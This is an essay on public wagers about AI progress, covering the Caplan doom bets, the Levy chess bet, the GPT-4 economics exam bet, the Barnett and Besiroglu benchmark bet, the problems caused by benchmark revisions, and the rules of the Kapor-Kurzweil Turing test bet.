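Caplan (2017) published his first end-of-the-world bet, with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, on the same terms but for larger sums. Caplan paid $250 and is due $500, also adjusted for inflation, in January 2030.

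Let s be the probability that the world survives and Colbourn pays. If Caplan could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, he gains over four years when

s × 500 > 250 × 1.02^4

so s must exceed about 54%. For the thirteen years of the bet with Yudkowsky, the same calculation gives about 65%. Caplan himself described that first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

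The 54% threshold assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $250 before any catastrophe, so that he gives up something even if the world ends. If he would have left it invested until 2030, extinction would have made the investment worthless too. He would then gain from the bet however small the chance of survival, as long as his investments would not have doubled and Colbourn can be relied on to pay. The economist Scott Sumner raised a related point in a 2017 comment, asking how the arrangement differed from an ordinary loan.

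As a loan, the bet is expensive for Colbourn. Repaying twice the money after four years is about 19% a year on top of inflation, and a bank might well charge less. Caplan writes that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to. Their failure to borrow is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% still sees a 60% chance of having to repay the debt.

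The side that pays first also risks the other side not paying. Ted Sanders, another commenter in 2017, thought the most important uncertainty was whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. A reader named Sam suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his belief in the danger. Someone who expects to die before a debt falls due has little reason to save for it. If Caplan thinks there is a 10% chance that Colbourn will not pay even if the world survives, the chance of survival he needs rises from 54% to about 60%.

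Yudkowsky drafted the 2017 terms to handle some of these problems. If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another or ask a third party. If Caplan dies, his heirs collect, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the money if that heir inherited more than $200 from him. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", a test that anyone could apply.

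In an ordinary bet, nobody pays until the end, so inflation reduces the value of both stakes. At 3% a year, a sum promised for ten years' time will buy about a quarter less than it would today. The odds stay the same only if both sides would be paid at the same time. Someone who bets that an event will happen by a certain year may collect early, while the opponent must wait for the deadline and would receive money that is worth less.

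Long Bets removes the risk of default by collecting both stakes at the start, but the bettors lose the interest they could have earned. Ellen proposed a cheaper precaution, asking anyone who accepted his offer to prove that they had $25,000 in cash, or at least a well-paid job and savings. They would still have to keep that money available until the bet ended.

### Arguments for and against betting on beliefs

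The best-known argument for betting comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok (2012), who urged the election forecaster Nate Silver to bet on his own forecasts in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*. In one version, a blind trust would bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election, so he would have no financial reason to want either candidate to win. But because the side is chosen at random, he would also earn nothing extra, on average, for being accurate. Letting an opponent choose the side is a better check on accuracy, because the opponent profits from any error they can spot.

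In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok explains that the tax both takes money from people who talk nonsense and makes them talk less of it, because the prospect of a bet forces them to think carefully and say exactly what they mean. He asserts that even small bets change what people say, and gives this as one reason why prediction markets with small stakes work well. The success of those markets is at best indirect evidence about a bet between two people, because traders in a market also correct each other. Ellen's bet is a small example in Tabarrok's favour. Eleven days after announcing it, Ellen lowered his estimate of the probability of a crash from a quarter to about one in eight, which meant he expected to lose $1,250 on average. Ellen said that Abramovitch had thought the question through carefully, and kept to the bet.

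Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, doubts that small bets show what people think. A few hundred dollars hardly affects a professor's finances, so Cowen compares such bets to loyalty to a sports team. He argues that people reveal their beliefs through whom they marry and how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok answers that these choices, like a portfolio of shares, can't show what someone believes about thousands of separate questions. Cowen also fears that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan partly agrees, but concludes in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax* that such an obligation would also tax people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

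Differences in wealth make bets harder to interpret. A reader of the crash bet noted that a stake shows seriousness only in relation to a person's income, and Ellen replied that his own income was not high. Bettors can choose an amount that matters to the poorer one and accept that it is a token for the richer one. If the richer one put in more to compensate, the odds would change.

Risk aversion narrows the range of acceptable odds. Suppose that halving a person's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases, which economists model with a logarithm. Someone with $50,000 would then take Abramovitch's side only if they thought the chance of a crash was below 12%, and someone with $20,000 would take Ellen's only if they thought it was above 26%. Two such people with estimates of 14% and 25% would both refuse, although both would expect to make money. Stakes of $50 and $250 would bring both thresholds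 back to about 17%. When a reader asked what advantage the larger sums had over $50 and $250, Abramovitch answered that small bets allow cheap signalling and larger ones make people at least a little more serious. Bettors therefore have to find stakes large enough to be taken seriously without letting fear of loss distort the odds too much.

The publicity from a bet is sometimes worth more than the stake. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn agreed that the signal sent by another of his bets was part of its value. He thought a smaller sum would have had less impact and said he had offered to go up to $250,000. A person with an unpopular view may reasonably accept a bad bet for the attention, so the odds are a poor guide to what they believe. Fame can also keep people from betting. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado sides with Tabarrok but remarks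 that Cowen, who has more than twenty times as many Twitter followers as Dourado, probably finds all the challenges exhausting. A well-known person could announce in advance which challenges they will consider, for example by setting a minimum stake.

Hedging makes a bet an even worse guide to the bettor's beliefs. The economics writer Noah Smith once took two bets that together ensured he could not lose, so they revealed nothing about his opinion. Ellen treated the crash bet partly as a hedge, because he wanted to give any winnings to an organiser who could mobilise communities against AI companies weakened by a crash. Money would be worth more to him after a crash than without one, so he had a reason to bet even at a small expected loss. Yudkowsky made his bet with Caplan partly as a joke. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to use Caplan's luck to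 the world's advantage. He warned that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief. Tabarrok replies that most bets between two people are too unusual to offset elsewhere. That makes Smith's strategy hard to repeat, but it doesn't rule out motives like Ellen's. The simplest safeguard is for each side to publish its probability beside the odds, as Ellen and Abramovitch did.

Readers also need the odds to judge a long run of wins, because only the odds show whether a win was difficult. One commenter told Caplan that he could bet ten economists that the dollar would escape hyperinflation, win all ten bets and still have no right to boast.

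Some people won't gamble for religious, legal or personal reasons. Those who object only to profiting from a wager can send the stakes to charity, as on Long Bets and in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Those who object to wagering itself can do without money, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did when they staked only credit for the better forecast. Leaving out money also avoids the problems of unequal wealth and of collecting a debt years later. A bet for reputation affects the loser's standing only if people remember it, so the bettors need to publish the terms and both probabilities where readers can find them when the result comes in.

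## Using an existing contest, exam or benchmark as the test

Bettors who have agreed on odds still need a test, and the easiest option is one that someone else already runs. Christiano and Yudkowsky used the Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers write new problems every year for reasons unrelated to any bet. The organisers do the hard work, the rules exist before the argument starts, and neither bettor can change them once money depends on the result.

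The drawback of an existing test is that its designers had another purpose. A professor writes an exam to rank students who took the course, and researchers build a benchmark to compare systems, so either may be a poor proxy for the ability in dispute. The people who run the test also have no obligation to the bettors and may correct, replace or abandon it before the bet ends.

### David Levy's chess bet

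In 1968 David Levy, a strong Scottish chess player, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500, then worth $1,250, that it wouldn't. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how Donald Michie, their host that evening, took half of the bet. Two more AI researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, joined later and raised the total to more than double the original sum, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *David Levy*.

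Levy would win if no program beat him in a tournament match before the ten years were up. Chess already had rules for who wins, so the bettors hardly needed resolution criteria, but they did need someone to arrange a match. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy explaining that he saw no point in a formal challenge until 1977, when the programs had become good enough. In August and September 1978 he played Chess 4.7, a program running on a mainframe computer, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

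Settling a bet with an independent test doesn't ensure that the loser pays. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid Levy promptly, but Kozdrowicki did not. In February 1979 Levy named Kozdrowicki in the computer chess association's newsletter and reported several unsuccessful telephone calls and letters.

Levy won a second bet, which ran for five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him. In December 1989 he lost all four games of a match in London to the program Deep Thought, whose developers collected $5,000, including $1,000 of Levy's money. McCarthy's prediction came true after twenty-one years instead of ten.

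The bet was a good test of McCarthy's prediction, which was about beating Levy. It was a less reliable measure of progress in computer chess, because it compared programs with one man, whose play got worse. By 1989 Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, and the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* attributes his defeat partly to blunders by a "rusty" player. Deep Thought's team had meanwhile added thirty new terms to the formula the program used to judge positions. The 4–0 score therefore reflects both a better program and a weaker Levy. A match against any active player of his rank would have separated these two effects.

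Levy also made bets on a single type of chess ending, rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 he bet the developers of the chess program CHAOS $100 that they could not make a computer play it correctly for both sides within a year. They paid, admitting that the task was so hard they had not managed to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. About a year later he learned that he had lost.

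Levy had underestimated how differently a computer could approach the problem. In the 1970s, the programmer Ken Thompson heard him say that computers would never play this ending. Thompson worked out overnight that a computer could solve it completely by storing the right move for every position in a table. Levy dismissed the idea, but a program that looks up its moves plays the ending correctly, even if it has none of an expert's skill. Bettors who care how a machine gets its result have to restrict the method in their terms, because the rules of a contest for people seldom do.

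### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet that the world would not end, gave ChatGPT a D on his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he expected AI to do the same. Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at Epoch AI, bet him in January 2023 that it would not. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, published the terms:

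- By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam only once.
- Caplan will grade the answers as if one of his students had written them. If the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.
- Barnett pays his $500 in advance.
- If Barnett suspects that an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist whom both accept. That economist can replace the exam with an earlier one. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

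The terms don't explicitly require Caplan to refund the $500 Barnett paid in advance, in addition to paying the bet, if Barnett wins. Without the refund, Barnett would only get his own stake back.

The requirement of five As out of six is stricter than it looks. Suppose an AI has the same chance, a, of getting an A on each exam, and that the results are independent. Barnett's chance of winning is then

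a^6 + 6 × a^5 × (1 − a)

Caplan later wrote that he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had a 50% chance of getting an A on each exam, Barnett would have had only an 11% chance of winning, so at equal stakes the bet was excellent for Caplan by his own estimate. For the two men to have equal chances, an AI would need about a 74% chance of an A on each exam.

Caplan's forecast failed within three months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, used it to retake the exam. It scored 73 out of 100, which was well above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him, since even a C that year would not have surprised him.

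He did not concede the bet. He still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and he remarked that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. On the formula above, those odds of losing imply that he thought an AI would get an A on roughly nine exams in ten. The bet stayed open. Traders at one point gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to the related markets listed under Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

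Caplan at first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his own blog post about the exam. Researchers call it contamination when a system has seen a test or its answers during training. Friends assured him that this hadn't happened, but he also tried GPT-4 on an exam he had just written for a new course, which had no earlier exams. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. A test written after a system was trained is much stronger evidence against contamination than a developer's assurance. The terms of the bet don't require such a test, though using Caplan's most recent exams makes contamination less likely.

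Caplan was betting on exams that he wrote and graded himself, so they lacked the other usual advantage of an existing test, which is independence from the bettors. GPT-4 lost five marks out of fifteen on a question about testing a universal basic income. One reason Caplan gave was that it had missed the "real point" of such an experiment, which he thought was to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A reader protested that Caplan was marking GPT-4 down for disagreeing with his politics. Tabarrok can exclude an exam, but this is only a partial remedy because he can't change a grade. If Caplan graded so unfairly that Tabarrok threw out five exams, the bet would end without a winner and Caplan would avoid a loss.

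There is little sign that Caplan graded dishonestly. He published every answer and mark, and he gave GPT-4 two As that hurt his own side of the bet. Barnett ran the first exam himself and tried to grade as strictly as Caplan. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he reported the same grade, an A, "but not by a huge margin", and was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

Even a fairly graded A shows less about an AI than about a student. On the first exam, GPT-4 did best when it could rely on recall, getting full marks on two questions about what the economists Krugman and Landsburg had written. Its lowest scores, three and four out of ten, were on two questions that required it to apply theory to work out the effects of licensing mechanics and of faulty credit markets. Another professor, at the University of Rochester, gave GPT-4 an exam compiled from the finals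 of his second-year course, and it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. A bet on whether AI could do undergraduate economics, and not just Caplan's midterms, would have needed exams from several professors.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

Barnett had bet against rapid progress nine months before he bet on it against Caplan. In April 2022 someone wrote on the forum LessWrong that there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with a list of seven events in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at three to one in their favour.

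| Event | Main conditions | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| High score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing gives 25%, so 80% need not show great competence |
| Very large training run for one model | More than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have reached this easily |
| High score on MATH, competition mathematics | Above 90%, without a calculator or running code | About 80% of the problems were routine |
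| High score on APPS, programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems, counting only the first answer | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano's criteria, with problems clearly absent from the training data | Christiano may have overestimated the difficulty |
| Robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher | Errors in under 1% of tests, in less than 120% of a person's time | Probably right to doubt this |
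| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, by Tesla's figures | Most people drive much further in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he thought the chance of at least two of the events happening was above 75%. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

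Seven events look like a broad test, but Barnett and Besiroglu could afford to be wrong about only one of them. If each event independently had probability r, their chance of winning was

(1 − r)^7 + 7 × r × (1 − r)^6

This falls below one half once r exceeds about 23%. In practice, better AI would make several of the events likely at once, and that correlation would have helped them somewhat. They still had to be right about nearly every benchmark they chose, including some that Barnett had not looked at closely.

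MATH is the clearest example. Barnett had relied on its creators calling the problems difficult and on the best published score, which was only 6.9%. After an AI did much better in 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that Wolfram Alpha, a calculation website, could solve many of them. He also realised that the low score came from GPT-2, a small and outdated model, after extra training. He cut his estimate of their chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He would have learned more by spending an hour with the problems beforehand than he did from the published scores.

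By late 2022 he thought they would probably lose. On 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, he conceded and asked the takers how to pay them. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Both men paid. One taker accepted the money on the condition that he could return it if progress turned out unexpectedly slow.

They settled the bet based on a forecast of the result, since nobody had shown in March 2023 that two of the events had happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of its 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had done so. The Olympiad event happened in July 2025, when two companies' systems reached the gold threshold. By one reader's count three years after the offer, AI had also met all the benchmark conditions, but not the ones for the dishwasher robot and Tesla. On that count, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet anyway.

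After losing, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. The second date remained much later because he expected regulation, war and other obstacles to delay the effects of impressive software. One reader argued that he should now accept the short timelines he had bet against. But he lost mostly on benchmark scores, and he had said from the start that there was a "huge gap" between those and a large effect on the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because people who expected abrupt change and people who expected gradual change could both accept them, but that choice made the bet less informative about the main dispute.

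### When the yardstick changes

Barnett wrote on the page of the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he would lose unless something strange happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the bet's benchmarks. In 2026, events of roughly this kind affected three well-known benchmarks. No bet in this section depended on those benchmarks, but each event could easily have cast doubt on a bet that did.

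#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

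Suppose two people had bet in 2025 on whether an AI would reach 90% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026. Astra's score corresponds to about 42 problems out of 43, so the optimist would claim the money. The sceptic could answer that they had bet on a test with 50 problems, and 42 out of 50 is only 84%. If the terms just said "FrontierMath Tier 4", both readings would be reasonable.

Naming the benchmark's edition and date in the terms would prevent the argument, but freezing the version this way also preserves its errors. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, an AI that solves it correctly gets no credit, and enough such problems would keep it from scoring 90%. Bettors can avoid this by agreeing that the same percentage will apply to any corrected edition that appears before the result, and that later corrections will not affect the bet.

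Economists need a similar rule because statistical agencies routinely revise their figures. In their bet on explosive growth, MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues (2026) agreed that later data revisions would not reopen the bet. If the agency abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether an AI can fix problems in real software. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The Decoder reported the announcement in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

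These faults distort scores in opposite directions. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the set, had flawed tests, so a programmer who fixed every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. A model that remembered the expected fixes could pass even the flawed tests. In a bet with a 90% threshold, a sceptic who lost could attribute the high score to memory, and an optimist who lost could blame the tests.

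A model may score well on an existing test because it memorized the answers in training. To check for this, the terms could require a similar score on problems written after the model was trained, much as Caplan gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course. This is easier to apply than the rule in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, which excluded any result where "some of the test examples were included in the training set", because outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. Read strictly, that rule would also disqualify a score if a single question had leaked.

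Because a benchmark can turn out to be flawed, both sides need to agree in advance on a fallback benchmark and threshold, and on what triggers the switch. Without an agreed trigger, each side would wait for the scores and then argue for the benchmark on which it had won. OpenAI's announcement would be a poor trigger on its own, because the company competes on SWE-bench Verified and could gain by discrediting it. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch AI did not rate the benchmark "Flawed" until 3 September, more than six months after OpenAI's audit. If a bet ended in June 2026, the choice between those two triggers could decide which test counted.

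#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day the model came out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in context during a long task.

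A bet on a score of 90% would therefore have been won under one result and lost under the other that day. Requiring an official result would not have helped, since both were official. The terms needed to name the harness and any limits on cost, number of attempts and outside tools. Barnett and Besiroglu had included a simple rule of this kind when they banned calculators from MATH, though a reader questioned the ban because a powerful AI would naturally be able to use a calculator.

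The right harness depends on the claim in dispute. The foundation treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure, so it suits a bet on whether one model is better than another, or on how much a model can do without its maker's special software. If the bet is about a company's complete system, it makes little sense to exclude the software the company built for it. A threshold of 50% would have given the same winner with either harness, but nobody could have known that in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5%. Two people who can't agree on a harness probably mean different things by "AI", and they can make a separate bet on each score.

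## Building a test for the bet: Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

Bettors who find no suitable contest or benchmark can write a test of their own. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did so in 2002 for the first wager on the Long Bets site. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) includes an essay from each side and Kapor's prediction that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." They staked $10,000 each. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

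The Turing test needed detailed rules before anyone could bet on it. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges would communicate by text alone, and a machine would count as intelligent if they couldn't reliably tell it from a human. Turing didn't specify who the judges should be or how much they should know. Kurzweil (2014) recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* that he and Kapor took months to agree on the rules, and that even defining "machine" and "human" was hard.

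### What each man expected

Kapor thought that people, who have bodies, senses and emotions, learn mainly by living, with book learning as a layer on top. Much of this knowledge from experience is tacit, meaning nobody ever writes it down, so a machine can't learn it by reading. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. But he thought a "smart judge bent on exposing it" would succeed by asking about what it is like to be human.

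Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to match that before 2020. For the software, he planned on copying the brain's methods. Within 20 to 25 years, he wrote, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record how neurons connect. An AI with basic language skills could then educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. He agreed with Kapor that responding to emotion was the hardest part of the test, but he thought a machine could learn to do it because it is another thing the brain does.

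He also went beyond the bet, claiming that no set of tricks could let a machine pass a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence.

The test came close to capturing the central disagreement between the two men, which is rare in bets about AI. Kapor had named the kind of question a machine would fail, so both the verdict and the transcripts could test his theory. Language models then developed in a way that fits neither man's essay. They learned from enormous amounts of text, which Kapor thought could not work, and without the brain scans Kurzweil thought necessary.

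### The rules of 2002

Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor. The procedure in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, runs as follows:

1. **Committee.** Three people run the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone qualified to represent a middle position. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation tries to appoint the person who best represents his views, using his 2002 essay as the guide.
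2. **Participants.** The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, people whom the judges must tell apart from the machine. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Whoever called for the test supplies one computer.
3. **Interviews.** Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours. That is eight hours for each judge and 24 hours for one trial. The computer and the foils all try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent a life story.
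4. **Verdicts.** Each judge labels every candidate "human" or "machine" and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
5. **Pass mark.** The computer passes if at least two of the three judges label it human and its median rank is at least equal to the median rank of two or more foils. The median of three ranks is the middle one.

The replacement procedure suits such a long bet. The essays argue a case, and a stand-in whom neither man has met can also learn from them what to defend.

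### What the two conditions demand

A computer can fool all three judges and still fail. Suppose they rank the candidates like this, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every judge has mistaken foil C for the machine. The computer still fails the rank condition because its median rank matches or beats that of only one foil.

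Now suppose that the judges can't tell the computer from the foils at all. A candidate meets the rank condition if no more than one of the other three has a higher median. At least two of the four candidates always satisfy this. By symmetry, the computer is as likely as any foil to be one of them, so its chance of meeting the condition is at least 2 ÷ 4, or one half. Ties raise the chance a little. If the three judges rank independently and at random, an average of 2.25 candidates meet the condition, which gives the computer a chance of

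2.25 ÷ 4 = 9/16, or about 56%

A machine that imitated a person perfectly would therefore fail about 44% of single trials. This is a high standard for judging whether the machine has reached human level, and the result depends a lot on luck.

The other condition is redundant if each judge labels exactly one candidate a machine and ranks that candidate last. If two judges rank the computer last, its median rank is 1 and every foil's median is at least 2, so the computer has already failed on rank.

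But the rules don't tell judges to label exactly one machine, and suspicious judges may label several. In an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), participants talked for five minutes to a single partner and judged real people to be human only 67% of the time. If each judge in the bet were that suspicious, a real person would get at least two "human" verdicts with a probability of

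3 × 0.67² × 0.33 + 0.67³ ≈ 75%

One real person in four would fail. The committee could avoid this by telling the judges that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine.

### Trials, sessions and the deadline

The rules call a complete test a session, and each session has at least three trials. They don't explain how to combine the results. For a machine with a 9/16 chance in each trial, and with new judges and foils every time, the choice matters a great deal:

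| Requirement for passing the session | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Pass at least one of three trials | 92% |
| Pass at least two of three | 59% |
| Pass all three | 18% |

The wording slightly favours the first reading, because a computer passes "the Turing Test" as soon as it meets both conditions, which apply to one set of interviews. But if one success is enough, it is hard to see why the bettors wanted three trials, so Kapor could reasonably argue that the computer must pass a majority of them. The rules also leave open whether the same judges and foils serve in every trial. If the same judges serve throughout, a single gullible one affects all the results.

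Kurzweil and the other committee members may call for a session before 2029 if they pay for it or raise the money. The foundation may also call for one, and it can refuse to conduct more than two early sessions if it finds them too burdensome. Extra sessions can only help Kurzweil, because a pass wins him the bet and an early failure doesn't settle it. If one successful trial out of three is enough to pass a session, a machine with a 20% chance in each trial has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing. Over two early sessions and the final one, its chance of passing at least once rises to 87%. If a majority of trials were required, its chance over the three sessions would be about 28%.

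Three trials take 72 hours of interviews, so the cost discourages repeated attempts. Whoever calls an early session must pay for it, but the rules don't assign the cost of the final session to anyone.

The deadline has two wordings. "By 2029" in the headline could mean before 1 January 2029, but under the detailed rules Kurzweil wins if a computer passes "prior to the end of the year 2029". The detailed rules are the better guide, since they schedule the final session during 2029, which would be pointless if the bet had already ended. They also require a computer to have passed the test, not just to be capable of passing it. Christiano and Yudkowsky left that distinction unclear in their Olympiad forecasts.

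The committee has to decide on everything else, including the equipment, the instructions to participants and the checks against cheating. It must also decide how to resolve its own deadlocks, and it could deadlock on that decision too. A majority-vote rule would have solved this problem.

The biggest question the two men left to the committee is how skilled the judges should be. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said his version of the test would last several hours, with a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. Kapor also assumed a smart judge in his essay. But the rules don't require any expertise, only that the committee use its "best judgment".

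### Amendments and the unenhanced human

Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules by agreement. If either is unavailable, the committee can change them. Four grounds justify a change:

- The rules are inconsistent.
- They conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine.
- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible to carry out.

The first and last grounds let the bettors repair mistakes. The other two are much broader, and "unfair" could cover almost any complaint. This does little harm while both men are available, because each can veto a change. If one becomes unavailable, his side has a single seat on a committee of three and no guaranteed veto. The rules also don't forbid changes after a session has begun. A safer version would freeze the rules once someone calls a session, so nobody could amend them in response to a result.

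Committee members, judges and foils must all be biological humans, as the term was understood in 2001. Their intelligence must not have been enhanced by machines, whether internal, such as neural implants, or external, such as computers. People genetically engineered beyond the human level of 2001 are also excluded. A computer may use any nonbiological technology, but no living neurons. It may use electronic copies of neurons, which kept open the route to AI that Kurzweil expected.

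In 2002 the clause about outside help may have looked like a precaution for a distant future, but today it would stop a foil from asking a chatbot what to write and a judge from running the answers through AI-detection software. Taken literally, it could also exclude anyone who has ever become better at thinking by using a computer, so the committee would probably have to limit it to help during the test.

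### The Eugene Goostman claim

The rules had their first practical use in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning. The program had posed as a 13-year-old boy who was a non-native English speaker. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be*, it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organisers had set the pass mark at 30%.

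The pass mark had a weak basis. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson points out that Turing predicted machines would fool people 30% of the time by 2000 but never made this a condition for passing.

Kurzweil declined to claim victory. He argued that the boy's age and poor English restricted the conversation, although the university had called it unrestricted, and that five minutes was short enough for a program to fool naive judges. He also published his own chat with the program. When he put two marbles in a bowl and added two more, it answered "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the number. It kept complaining that he hadn't said where he lived, even after he told it. *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014) traces such evasions to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rephrased what users typed and reacted to keywords. Entrants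 in an earlier contest, the Loebner Prize, had also given their programs personas with ready-made excuses.

On Twitter, the foundation asked whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014) records that Kapor replied, "Not at all." Goostman would have failed even on the organisers' own figures, because it had convinced one judge in three and the bet requires two in three. The detailed rules let both bettors reject the claim for the same reasons, and Kurzweil, who stood to gain from it, did so publicly.

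### The UC San Diego experiments

The next serious claim came from controlled experiments with much better machines. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a third with longer conversations.

The participants in the first two experiments were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 online workers. In each round, one participant acted as interrogator and exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time in a split window. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which one was human. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The median conversation contained eight messages.

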